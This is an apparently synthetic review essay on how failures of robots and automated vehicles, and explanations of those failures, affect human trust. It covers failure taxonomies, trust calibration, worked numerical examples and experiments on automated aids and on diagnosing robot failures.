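# Learning from failures of robots and automated vehicles: effects on human trust, and how failures are reported

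## What counts as a failure, an explanation and trust

When robots and automated vehicles fail, the people who depend on them must decide whether to keep using them. Research on that decision comes from robotics, psychology, accident investigation and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). The failure can be as small as a warehouse robot bringing a worker the wrong box. Nobody is hurt, but to pack her order she must send the robot out again or walk to the shelf herself.

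The worker is the robot's *operator*, meaning anyone who supervises, works with or rides in such a system. (A business that runs vehicles is a *fleet company*.) Her *trust* is her willingness to depend on the robot when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Her *reliance* is what she does, which here is either sending the robot or walking herself. *Calibrated trust* matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. She has it if, for example, the robot handles large boxes well and small ones poorly, and she checks only the small ones. *Misuse* is relying on a system when one should not, and *disuse* is failing to rely on it when one should. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, attributes misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little. That is often right, though a worker in a hurry may also use a robot she distrusts.

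People judge whether someone or something deserves trust on three grounds. *Ability* is competence, here at finding the right box. *Integrity* is honesty. A robot that displays a doubtful scan as certain lacks integrity, however often it finds the right box. *Benevolence* is good will, which in a machine can mean little more than the priorities its makers gave it. Rezaei Khavas notes that older research on automation dealt almost entirely with ability, because people don't expect devices like thermostats to be dishonest. Research on robots has since added integrity and benevolence.

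Suppose the wrong box held a corrosive cleaner, and the worker read the label just before she opened it. This is a *near miss*, a failure that could have caused harm but did not. *Trust repair* is anything the robot, its maker or her manager then says or does to restore her trust, such as an apology, a denial or a promise to do better. A *failure explanation*, a statement of why a failure happened or could happen, is also a form of trust repair, and the only one of these that gives her information about the cause.

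### Four kinds of failure

In the sense that matters for trust, a *failure* is an event in which a system does not do what it was designed to do or what its user reasonably expected. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, defines failure to include cases that only the user perceives as failures, because people sometimes take intentional but unexpected behaviour for a mistake. It also separates a failure from its causes. A fault, such as poor lighting, puts the system into an error state, such as being unable to recognise a face, and the error produces the failure that the user sees.

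Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020) sort failures differently in *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*. Their taxonomy is called the Delft taxonomy, after the university of one of its seven authors. They ask who acted, whether the actor did what the designers intended, and whether, in hindsight, the actor ought to behave that way. The answers give four types of failure. The warehouse examples in the last column are invented to illustrate them.

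| Type | As intended? | Right in retrospect? | Example from Tolmeijer and colleagues | The wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes | No | Users neglect a function because its command is less intuitive than the designer thought | The robot accepts half a product code and fetches the nearest match, as programmed |
| System | No | No | The robot stops in the middle of a room for no reason | The scanner misreads the label |
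| Expectation | Yes | Yes | The robot drives off in mid-interaction because its battery needs charging | The robot brings an approved substitute, and the worker did not know the rule |
| User | No | Yes, if a design failure led to the act; no, if an expectation failure did | Someone stands in the robot's way | The worker types the wrong shelf number |

The clearest reason to tell the worker the cause is that all four cases look the same to her but call for very different responses: checking small labels, learning the substitution rule, typing more carefully, or asking for a better search function.

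Tolmeijer and colleagues tried the scheme on a robot that served as an information terminal in a care home for a total of just over a year. The logs recorded 1,605 times when the robot could not recover from a navigation problem and had to ask for help. That is about one failure every two hours of operation, or one for every seven interactions, since the robot had about 3.5 interactions an hour. Hardware failures were far rarer. The researchers then scored each type of failure from 1 to 4 for its likely damage to trust and multiplied that by a frequency score. Software failures had the highest risk score (9), but only because they were so common. "Commission" failures, in which the robot does something the user did not expect, had the highest damage score (4).

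That ranking deserves some caution, because the damage scores rest on interviews and the authors' own judgement, as they admit. The categories also overlap. Their example of a commission failure comes from an interview with a participant who complained that the robot seemed stupid because it would "start talking to a wall". The robot did so because it had misclassified what it saw, which looks more like a system failure than a machine doing what its designers intended. The authors also describe a robot that puzzles its user by turning or not turning. They count this as an expectation failure, but add that a design failure probably caused it, because the robot did not make its behaviour clear. When one event fits two categories, they advise dealing with the originating failure first.

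Almost all the failures in the studies that Honig and Oron-Gilad collected were technical. A few studies looked at breaches of social norms, and none at human error.

### What an explanation has to contain

An explanation can help the worker calibrate her trust only if it lets her predict when the robot will fail again and when it won't. "I brought the wrong box because I misidentified it" describes only the error state, which she could have guessed. "The shelf light was reflecting off the label" identifies the fault, so she can predict that the same thing will happen with other shiny labels under that light, and probably not elsewhere.

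Tolmeijer and colleagues show how a robot might produce an explanation from its own plan. A user sends a robot to a destination, but it starts to turn on the spot. Its plan has two steps, turning and driving. Driving requires a good estimate of the robot's position, which turning provides. To answer the question "why are you turning?", the software removes the position estimate from the effects of turning and runs the plan again. Without the estimate, the robot cannot drive and never reaches its destination, so the turn was necessary. The robot can then report that it is turning to find out where it is, which it needs to know to arrive. This method explains a sound plan that surprised somebody, but it doesn't help when the robot's scanner is broken and its model of the world is wrong, unless something else has detected the fault.

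The same authors list explaining a failure and fixing it as separate remedies. They recommend explanation for design, system and expectation failures, but a fix only for system failures. They write that explanations should make the robot more transparent and understandable "in order to repair trust". That aim is open to question, because if the robot really does misread one small label in five, an honest explanation ought to lower the worker's trust in it for small boxes. An explanation that raised her trust would do her a disservice.

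### The dispute over "automation failure"

Human-factors researchers have argued at length over what counts as a failure when the system extends beyond one robot and one user. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, complained that researchers rarely define the term, so it is unclear which failures fairly test a theory about human performance. They found some definitions too narrow and others too broad, and used three aviation events to challenge the narrow ones. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) summarises Skraaning and Jamieson's classification, which includes elementary failures of isolated components, systemic failures in how equipment and logic interact, and breakdowns between people and automation. Human and organisational slips form a separate group.

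The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the narrow view is uncomfortable. Boeing had added a software function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. In two fatal crashes, MCAS received false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air and acted as programmed. By that view the automation worked, even though, as van Paassen and colleagues point out, a person watching the same signal during a normal climb would have concluded that the sensor had failed. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, accepts that automation can perform as designed and still lead to a safety event, and he wants his profession to concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing.

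Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, agrees with Skraaning and Jamieson about the complexity but doubts their proposed solution. She writes that people generally understand automation failure as performance below a widely accepted standard or expectation. This is hard to apply, because someone must decide whether the system includes people and organisational processes, and whether the company's evaluators, a court or society at large should judge if it met the expectation. Her more practical worry is that the terms used after an accident affect who is blamed. Investigators look at development and testing if the problem is called "automation failure", and at the operator's training if it is called "human performance". In either case, they may overlook an organisation or oversight agency that already knew of the problem. Even the term "inadequate training"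 may hide an interface so poor that nobody could have learned it on the job.

Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, widens the definition of failure further to cover whole teams of people and machines, and objects to treating human errors as a separate category. A driver's wrong idea of what a car can do, for example, may come from the car's design or from the name its maker gave the feature. She also describes an experiment with simulated drone crews in which a confederate played an artificial teammate. When a display failed, crew members passed each other the missing information. When the supposed artificial teammate failed, they badgered it or gave up on the target, and some assumed they were at fault.

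Chiou would keep the classification but let its labels overlap, so that one event brings together everyone responsible for a part of it. She also sees a use for it in testing. Her position seems the better one. Skraaning and Jamieson wanted realistic failures for experiments, and a list of mechanisms serves that purpose well, but it is a poor basis for judging who was responsible. Research on trust has to put the operator's point of view first because operators, as van Paassen and colleagues observe, regard any loss of support as a failure of the automation, whichever component caused it.

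### Two routes from failure to trust

Knowing why a failure happened can affect trust in two ways. In the direct route, someone tells the operator the cause. This changes her understanding of the robot but not the robot itself, so any benefit has to come from what she does differently, such as checking the shiny labels.

In the institutional route, an organisation carries out a *post-incident analysis*, a structured inquiry into what happened, why, and what should change. It then corrects the system and publishes its findings. The robot may have improved, so more trust may be warranted even if the operator never learns why it failed. But she has seldom seen the repair, so her trust in the robot depends on her trust in the manufacturer, fleet company or investigator reporting it. Tolmeijer and colleagues deliberately left institutional trust out of their taxonomy, which they intended as a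 robot-centred guide. Most laboratory work on trust repair also concerns what a robot says or does, so applying its results to published accident reports requires further argument.

The distinction is sharper for road vehicles. *Level 2 driver assistance* steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise at all times. (SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels.) Such a driver can make some use of an explanation, although van Paassen and colleagues describe a case where it doesn't help. In "phantom braking", the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, and the driver has no quick way to override it. An *automated driving system* (ADS), at Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task within set conditions. A passenger in a driverless taxi who learns that its software mistook a shadow for a kerb can do little except decline the next ride, so the correction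 matters far more to her than the explanation.

The institutional route also depends on people admitting what went wrong. A *no-blame investigation* is an inquiry meant to prevent recurrence rather than to assign fault or liability. Crash-reporting laws differ from place to place in how far they provide for such investigations. Chiou's point about labels applies here because an organisation corrects only what its investigators thought to examine.

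### Measuring trust

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. These are easy to give, and several have been formally validated, but Rezaei Khavas lists serious weaknesses. Participants may shape their answers to please the experimenter. They claim more trust in an imagined situation than they would show in a risky one. Most studies ask only once, at the end, although trust changes throughout an encounter. Agreement between questionnaires is also less conclusive than it might seem. Chiou reports that one rating tool correlated surprisingly well with accepted trust scales, even though it was adapted from standards for judging the work of human intelligence analysts.

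Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. An experimenter can record how often a participant takes over from the robot, whether she assigns it the next task, or how often she follows its advice. Rezaei Khavas also suggests borrowing investment games from other fields, in which participants show their trust by how much they stake. Participants can lose their stake if they trust wrongly, a risk that a questionnaire doesn't carry. Honig and Oron-Gilad list willingness to use the system again among the things affected by how a robot handles failure. A form can record this willingness as a stated intention, but it counts as reliance only if the participant actually asks the robot for something again.

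These measures are only loosely related. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, the source of the field's most widely used definition of trust, held that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. But Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Dependence is also affected by other things, including the accuracy of the automation, the difficulty of the task and previous experience with it, according to Patton (2023) in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. The warehouse worker may send a robot she distrusts because the shelf is at the far end of the building. One person's reliance may still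 fall when her own trust falls, but the low correlation between people makes a questionnaire score a poor forecast of use.

Careless definitions add to the confusion. Tolmeijer and colleagues define trust in one place as willingness to rely on a robot and in another as a belief about what it will do, and they also write of trust "as reliance". An experiment that defines trust as reliance cannot show whether trust and reliance differ.

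None of these measures alone shows whether trust is calibrated. If the worker's score rises from four to five on a seven-point scale after an explanation, whether the change is good depends on how often the robot now brings the right box. Researchers cannot judge this unless they recorded or controlled the robot's performance. When they measure reliance, they need the same information, preferably for each case, to separate sensible use from misuse.

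Each kind of evidence has different limits. Theory can predict when knowing a failure's cause should raise or lower trust, but not by how much. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single sentence of explanation, though usually over a short encounter with little at stake. Tolmeijer and colleagues note the lack of long-term studies, as does Rezaei Khavas. Accident reports describe real harm and can establish its causes in detail, yet they rarely measure anyone's trust and offer no comparison case in which the public learned nothing. Surveys reach many people, including those who have never ridden in an automated vehicle, but record only what people say about these vehicles.

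## Why knowing the cause of a failure should change trust

A single failure shows that a system can go wrong, but not how often it will or under what conditions. Someone who knows the cause can often work out both, which is the main reason to expect their trust to change. The theories that describe this change come from human factors, social psychology and research on persuasion, and none implies that an explanation will always raise trust.

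### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See argue that people base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the grounds for trusting people that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995).

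Knowing the cause of a failure adds information about a machine's process to what the failure shows about its performance, so knowing about the glare lets the warehouse worker predict trouble with other shiny labels. If she also learns that the maker intended the scanner only for matt labels, she knows that her warehouse is using it outside its purpose. Lee and See report that trust based on several of these kinds of information tends to be sturdier than trust based on one. They also expect trust to suffer when what people infer does not match what they then observe, so a wrong account of the cause may also damage trust.

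The studies Lee and See review give some support to the idea that knowing the cause of a failure should change trust. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error, presumably because an operator can correct for a constant error. People also relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, such as a maintenance problem that is then repaired, from chronic ones, such as a software bug that remains. After an acute failure, trust falls and then recovers. With a chronic failure, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it, which can restore some trust even without a repair.

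These changes take time. In earlier experiments, Lee and Moray fitted them with a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form is dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ. Here T is present trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the machine kept performing as it does now, and τ is a time constant. After one τ, trust has moved about 63% of the way to T*. Their time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. If τ is long, a worker keeps distrusting a scanner well after a technician has fixed it. News of the repair might shorten the delay, but this equation has no term for it.

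The delay can become permanent, because an operator who stops using a machine often stops seeing how well it performs. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust did not fully recover in an experiment where reliability had improved. Information from another source is one of the few ways such an operator can learn that a machine has improved.

Lee and See also describe two aspects, besides calibration, of how well trust matches a machine's abilities. Trust has good *resolution* if large differences in capability produce equally large differences in trust. It has good *specificity* if it follows the capability of a particular function, or of the machine at a particular moment, and not just the machine's average capability. Knowing the cause of a failure should help most with specificity.

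### Where people locate the cause

Lee and See's theory leaves open how people judge a machine from its failure. One answer comes from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Bernard Weiner developed his version to explain success and failure at tasks. *Attribution Theory (B. Weiner)*, a reference page on instructional design, lists the causes he thought most important: ability, effort, task difficulty and luck. He classified them by locus (inside or outside the person), stability (lasting or passing) and controllability (whether someone could have prevented them). The table classifies four invented causes of the wrong box in the same way.

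| Cause | Locus | Stability | Who could have prevented it | What the worker should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner cannot resolve small print | Robot | Lasting | The maker | The same error on other small labels |
| A manager switched the robot to a fast, careless mode for one busy morning | Robot | Passing | The manager | Normal service once the mode is off |
| A lamp shines on glossy labels | Surroundings | Lasting | The warehouse | The same error wherever the lamp shines |
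| A visitor swapped two boxes | Surroundings | Passing | The visitor | Nothing new |

The stability of a cause, meaning how likely it is to persist, matters most for what a user should expect from the machine. Its controllability, meaning whether somebody could have prevented it, matters most for whom she should blame. Controllability is hard to apply to the machine itself, because a robot does not neglect its duties. If somebody could have prevented the failure, the user should blame a maker or a manager, and any loss of trust in honesty or good will should also concern them rather than the robot.

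The locus of a failure, meaning whether its cause lies in the robot or in its surroundings, is a poor guide to how much to rely on the robot. A maker that blames the lamp when the robot brings the wrong box may protect the robot's reputation, but the worker will get the wrong box again tomorrow if she sends the robot to the same shelf.

Harold Kelley's model of attribution, which AURA Lab's *attribution theory* outlines, is more useful to her because it describes how people find a cause in the first place. They consider *consensus* (do other robots misread this label?), *distinctiveness* (does this robot misread only this label?) and *consistency* (does it misread the label every time?). If the answer to all three is yes, the cause is probably the label or its lighting. If other robots read the label without trouble and this one misreads most labels, the fault is probably in this robot. An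 operator who sees one failure has almost none of this evidence, while the maker may have all of it in logs from a thousand robots.

*The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair* (Tomlinson and Mayer, 2009) brought Weiner's dimensions into research on how people regain trust in one another. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, 2021) later tested in two experiments whether victims who come to see the cause of an offense as unlikely to recur judge the offender to be fairer, and then extend more trust. The results supported this sequence for extensive apologies, compensation and structural change. Structural change is the most similar of these to a software correction, though judging fairness makes more sense for a company than for a robot.

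AURA Lab notes critics' objection that the theory makes everyday reasoning about causes look more rational and deliberate than it is. People also tend to attribute others' behaviour to character when the situation explains it better. If they do the same with robots, the worker will assume the robot is stupid before she considers the lamp.

An experiment with robots gives limited evidence that the kind of failure affects how reliable a robot seems, even when nobody explains the failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on a robot before and after watching a video of it. The researchers used terms from the study of human error: a slip is a right action carried out badly, a lapse is a failure of memory or attention, and a mistake is a wrong choice of action. Perceived reliability scores fell by 3.40 after a slip and 2.46 after a lapse,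 but barely changed (+0.19) after a mistake involving a thermos. Of the 58 participants who saw a slip or a lapse, 26 gave the earlier failure as a reason to bet against the robot, compared with 8 of the 56 who saw one of two mistakes. The researchers call the evidence for a difference weak. One possible explanation is that a robot still looks capable when it smoothly does the wrong thing.

### What a known cause is worth: an invented example

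Suppose an aid judges 100 images, 20 of them dark, and gets 10 wrong, all of them dark. Its user, working alone, gets 80% right on both bright and dark images. If the user is correctly told that the aid fails in the dark, they can use that explanation to decide when to take over, judging the dark images themselves and leaving the rest to the aid. In the last row of the table, the same explanation is false. The aid still makes 10 errors, but they are spread evenly, with eight on the 80 bright images and two on the 20 dark ones.

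| What the user does | Right on 80 bright images | Right on 20 dark images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every image alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Always relies on the aid | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Takes over in the dark; explanation true | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| Takes over in the dark; explanation false | 72 | 16 | 88 |

A user who always relies on the aid gets 90 images right, whether or not the explanation is true. Taking over *n* images changes that total by *n*(*u* − *a*), where *u* is the user's accuracy on those images and *a* is the aid's. For 20 images, the change is 20 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 6 if the explanation is true and 20 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −2 if it is false, so a user who acts on a false explanation does worse than one who heard none.

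A user who is unsure whether the explanation is true can calculate how sure they need to be to follow it. If *p* is the chance that it is true, following it changes the expected number of correct answers by 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*). This is positive when *p* is above one quarter, so even a doubtful explanation is worth following here. But if the user's accuracy in the dark were only 55%, a true explanation would gain one correct answer and a false one would lose seven, so the user would need to be more than 87.5% sure.

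A true explanation can also do harm. A user who is right only 40% of the time in the dark gets two fewer answers right by taking over there, because the aid is right half the time even at its worst. Users therefore need to know both where the aid fails and how well they would do in its place, and people can be poor judges of their own performance. Lee and See cite a study in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

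The user's average trust does not have to change. Someone who knew only that the aid was 90% accurate should have trusted it that much on every image. After the true explanation, the user should trust it 100% on bright images and 50% on dark ones, which still averages 90% across all the images. A questionnaire with a single score for trust could therefore show no change, even though the user now gets six more images right.

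Lee and See suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be better than a more capable system that people find hard to understand. Suppose, in the example, that a second aid makes 12 errors, all in the dark. A user who knows this and takes over in the dark still gets 96 right. If an aid makes 10 errors at random, the user has no rule for when to take over and can get at most 90 right.

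### Whether the explanation gets through

The user in the example understands the explanation at once and applies it perfectly. Honig and Oron-Gilad adapt an existing model of how people process warnings to describe what has to happen before a real person does the same. First, the robot or someone nearby has to signal the failure. The person must then notice the signal, attend to it for long enough, understand it and reconcile it with what she already believes. She then has to want to solve the problem, choose a response and carry it out. A bottleneck at any stage can hamper the later ones.

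In the warehouse, the message about glare might fail at almost any of these points. A warning light on the robot reaches only people who are looking at it. Research on warnings suggests that a short sound directing the worker to a longer written message would work better. She may read the message and still not understand it. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite work by Kim and Hinds, who found that explaining the cause could help people assign blame more accurately if the explanation matched their background knowledge. When it did not, people felt that they understood the system less. Even a worker who understands may settle for the first response that seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. She might decide never to send the robot again, so even a true explanation can lead to disuse.

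The model is a useful checklist for finding out why an explanation failed. It does not include how likely each breakdown is, which makes it hard to refute, and Honig and Oron-Gilad say that its details still need thorough testing.

Apologies, denials and explanations restore trust in some experiments and have no effect in others. To explain these mixed results, Pak and Rovira (2023) propose a model from Clemson University in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*. They treat trust repair as an attempt at persuasion and apply a well-known theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model. In this theory, people can change their minds by a *central route*, in which they think through substantive information, or by a *peripheral route*, in which they respond to a simple cue such as an expression of regret. The route depends on the listener as well as the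 message. For example, if a self-driving car swerves and apologises without giving a reason, a passenger who saw the pothole can supply the reason herself and still take the central route.

Pak and Rovira predict that trust repaired by the central route will last longer and better withstand later failures. Repeating an informative explanation should strengthen its effect, because people have more time to absorb it, while repeated apologies should become less effective. Explanations should work best on people who are able and motivated to think about them and not too busy. A worker in the middle of a rush is therefore more likely to respond to an apology than to an explanation that glare caused the failure, but the effect of the apology should be brief.

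The prediction about duration may explain a puzzling result from an online evacuation experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner. The robot's apologies and promises worked when it delayed them but not when it made them straight after its error. The researchers measured trust at the end, soon after the delayed messages but long after the immediate ones. Pak and Rovira suggest that the immediate messages may have had an effect at first that later wore off. Researchers could test this by measuring trust both soon after the immediate messages and at the end.

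In other cases, the model fits the results too easily. When an explanation failed in a study of self-driving cars, Pak and Rovira suggested that it may not have contained enough detail. But they estimated how informative each message was after the results were published, so they could always attribute a failed explanation to a lack of detail. They describe their interpretations as highly speculative and the model as interim.

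It also doesn't consider whether the explanation is true. "It fails in the dark" is just as specific and plausible when it is false, so a careful user with time to think could accept it by the central route, and the misplaced trust would last. An honest explanation that persuades a careful worker to trust the robot less would count as a failed repair. Honig and Oron-Gilad's sequence ends in action, so by their account a worker who now walks to the glossy shelf herself has dealt with the failure successfully.

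### Raising trust or calibrating it

Whether that worker counts as a success depends on the purpose of explanations. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Pak and Rovira likewise write that repair should restore the trust lost through a failure, not maximize it. But trust should return to its earlier level only if that level was appropriate. For example, a user who thought the aid was perfect before its first error should not regain that belief.

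There is still a serious argument for trying to raise trust. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021) describes disuse as a loss of productivity and over-reliance as a loss of safety. But disuse also reduces safety when the system is safer than the person who would replace it. Suppose an automated car crashes half as often as its owner does on the same roads. If an honest account of one crash leads her to drive herself instead, her risk of crashing doubles, and her passengers and pedestrians share some of that risk.

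Trust may also fall too far after a failure. Lee and See report that a machine's worst behaviour tends to determine how far people trust it, and that people who expect perfection may abandon automation once they find that it errs. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. People who stop using a system also stop seeing it succeed, so they may not learn that they trust it too little. In the invented example, a user who gives up on the aid gets 80 images right. A false explanation that persuades this user to rely on the aid again for the bright images helps, because it raises the total to 88.

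It does good only in comparison with disuse, however. The user could also get 90 by hearing a plain truth, that the aid is right 90% of the time and the user 80%. When trust is too low, accurate information should raise it, so calibration already covers the best cases for raising trust. It also covers the opposite cases. Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. More trust was the last thing that crew needed. (Dzindolet's experiments, in the next section, found that an explanation can produce unwarranted trust too.)

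The person who explains a failure often sells or runs the system, and blaming a temporary cause outside the machine makes the system look best. If companies are free to aim simply for higher trust, they have a strong reason to favor such explanations. When the failure recurs, the operator has grounds to doubt the company's honesty as well as the machine's ability.

The two aims conflict when people overreact to the truth. If users who are told "it fails in the dark" stop using the aid altogether, they get 80 right, when they would have got 90 right if told nothing. But saying nothing also has risks. *Trust as Extended Control* cites operators' curiosity as an important source of accidents in the robot industry, and suggests that curious operators are trying to reduce their uncertainty about the machine. A better remedy is to explain where the aid fails, how it compares with the user there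 and elsewhere, and when to take over. Calibration is therefore the better aim, though the explanation takes more work to write.

It is also harder for the listener, who may have no time to choose case by case. Lee and See note a proposal to give automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. This would prevent disuse regardless of the operator's trust, because the operator would have no choice. A passenger in a driverless taxi can still decline the ride. To decide, she needs to compare its risk with that of the journey she would make instead, and the cause of an earlier crash matters to her only so far as it changes that comparison.

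## Experiments on using and correcting a system once its faults are understood

Researchers have tested whether people who know the cause of a failure perform better than people who don't. Some experiments examined whether participants made better use of an automated aid. Others examined whether they could get a stuck robot moving again or find the flaws in a computer player's reasoning. The results are more encouraging for diagnosing faults than for relying on an automated aid.

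### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post. An earlier report for the Army Research Laboratory, *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), describes how the group set up this kind of task. Participants saw about 200 slides, roughly half of them with a soldier, for about three-quarters of a second each. The researchers told them that a computer routine scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human. The aid then showed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

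In the 2003 studies, participants initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Participants who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted". The explanation therefore prevents disuse of a good aid but also leads people to misuse a poor one.

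One plausible reason is that an explanation makes an error look less alarming. A routine that searches for contrasts could easily mistake a human-shaped shadow for a soldier. Someone who knows this can attribute an error to a difficult slide instead of concluding that the aid is broken. But she still doesn't know whether the aid gets 10 slides in 100 wrong or 40, and she needs that number to decide how much to trust it overall.

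The group had already found strong disuse in studies from 1999, which the army report summarises. Participants recorded their own answer and their confidence in it before they saw the aid's answer. After 200 slides, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. Participants then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count towards a reward, a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides. Among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had. When asked for reasons in one of the 1999 experiments, 23% of participants wrote that they did not trust the aid as much as themselves.

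These figures cast doubt on the idea that an honest comparison of accuracy will correct disuse, because most participants who were given one disregarded it. Together with the 2003 studies, they suggest that explaining why an aid makes errors can persuade people to use it even when telling them how many errors it makes does not. Explanations are therefore powerful, but also risky when the aid is poor.

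The coupon choice was also all or nothing, so participants could not leave the clear slides to the aid and judge the shadowy ones themselves. Only overall accuracy matters in such a choice, so knowing the cause of the errors cannot help anyone choose better. If an explanation still makes people choose the aid more often, it has improved their impression of the aid but not their judgement of when to use it.

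### When the aid answers first

A related study by the same group found more misuse than disuse. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students judged 226 slides, either alone or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. This time the aid answered before the students did. The researchers defined misuse as the probability that a participant erred when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability of erring when the aid was right. Misuse was 0.27 and disuse 0.13, and misuse was higher at all three levels of reliability.

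However, these are rates, and a good aid offers few occasions for misuse and many for disuse. The table shows roughly what the two rates imply for 200 slides. It assumes that they were the same for all three aids and treats them as ordinary error rates. (The researchers calculated them with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to spot the soldier from her general readiness to answer "present".)

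| Aid's accuracy | Participant's errors after correct advice | Participant's errors after wrong advice | Participant's total errors | Aid's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23.4 | 5.4 | 28.8 | 20 |
| 75% | 19.5 | 13.5 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 60% | 15.6 | 21.6 | 37.2 | 80 |

With the 90% aid, a participant would make over four times as many errors by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice, and would do worse than the aid alone. With the 60% aid, she would do much better than the aid alone, but most of her errors would come from accepting bad advice. An explanation that only made her trust the aid more would therefore tend to help with the 90% aid and hurt with the 60% aid.

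The figure of 0.27 probably overstates misuse. A slide that the aid gets wrong may be hard for people too, so some participants would have made the same error without advice.

Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that *automation bias*, the tendency to use an automated cue in place of searching for information oneself, may explain why people misused the aid in this study but disused it in the coupon studies. Participants who see the aid's answer first can save effort by adopting it, whereas those who see it second already have an answer of their own. The researchers describe this evidence as indirect because it comes from comparing separate studies. The studies also measured different behaviour, since participants answered every slide in this study but made a single choice about a reward in the coupon studies.

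### Warning people in advance

The participants who judged 226 slides learned early on how reliable their aid was. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the results imply that reliability did not affect automation bias. A warning that the aid was right only 60% of the time seems to have done little to make people resist its bad advice. The researchers suggest that continual feedback, for instance after every slide, might have worked better than one early figure.

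Other kinds of advance information have had more effect. Lee and See's review found that people would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller reduced the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm because it has sounded falsely before, by publicising how trustworthy the alarm was. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan asks how much background information new users need to trust a system appropriately. Her participants screened luggage in a simulation, with help from a system that was 70% reliable for part of the task.

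The content of a warning probably matters at least as much as its length. An operator can't tell from an accuracy figure such as 60% which answers to reject. She can compare the figure with her own accuracy, but the coupon studies suggest that many people won't act on the comparison.

### Getting a stuck robot moving again

When a household robot stops in the middle of a task, its owner may also need to know the cause in order to fix the problem. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what people without technical training need to be told. They simulated a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm, carrying an item such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons, including that the item was missing, hidden, out of reach or too close to other items, or that the robot's controller failed.

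The researchers wrote explanations that combined up to three pieces of information: the action that had failed, the last action that had succeeded (the "history") and the circumstance that caused the failure (the "context"). The examples in the table paraphrase what participants read when the item was hidden.

| Type of explanation | What participants read |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Action only | The robot could not find the object |
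| Action and context | The robot could not find the object because something hid it from view |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object |
| Action, history and context | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object because something hid it from view |

Participants first watched three videos of the robot succeeding. They then saw six failures, one for each cause, without explanation, and had to identify each cause and suggest a remedy. Next, they did the same for twelve more failures, this time with their group's type of explanation. Das and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 10 who answered everything correctly before receiving any explanation, which left 70, or 13 to 15 in each group.

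The researchers measured how much each participant's F1 score improved. This score is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed answers and wrong ones. Context made the largest difference to identifying causes, where explanations with context improved scores more than no explanation (p = 0.0012) or explanations without context (p = 0.014). For remedies, the researchers report a significant advantage only over no explanation (p = 0.007). Explanations with history also improved scores more than no explanation on both tasks, although history had no significant overall effect on the choice of remedy (p = 0.25). The fullest explanation helped especially with faults inside the robot, which participants could not see in the pictures.

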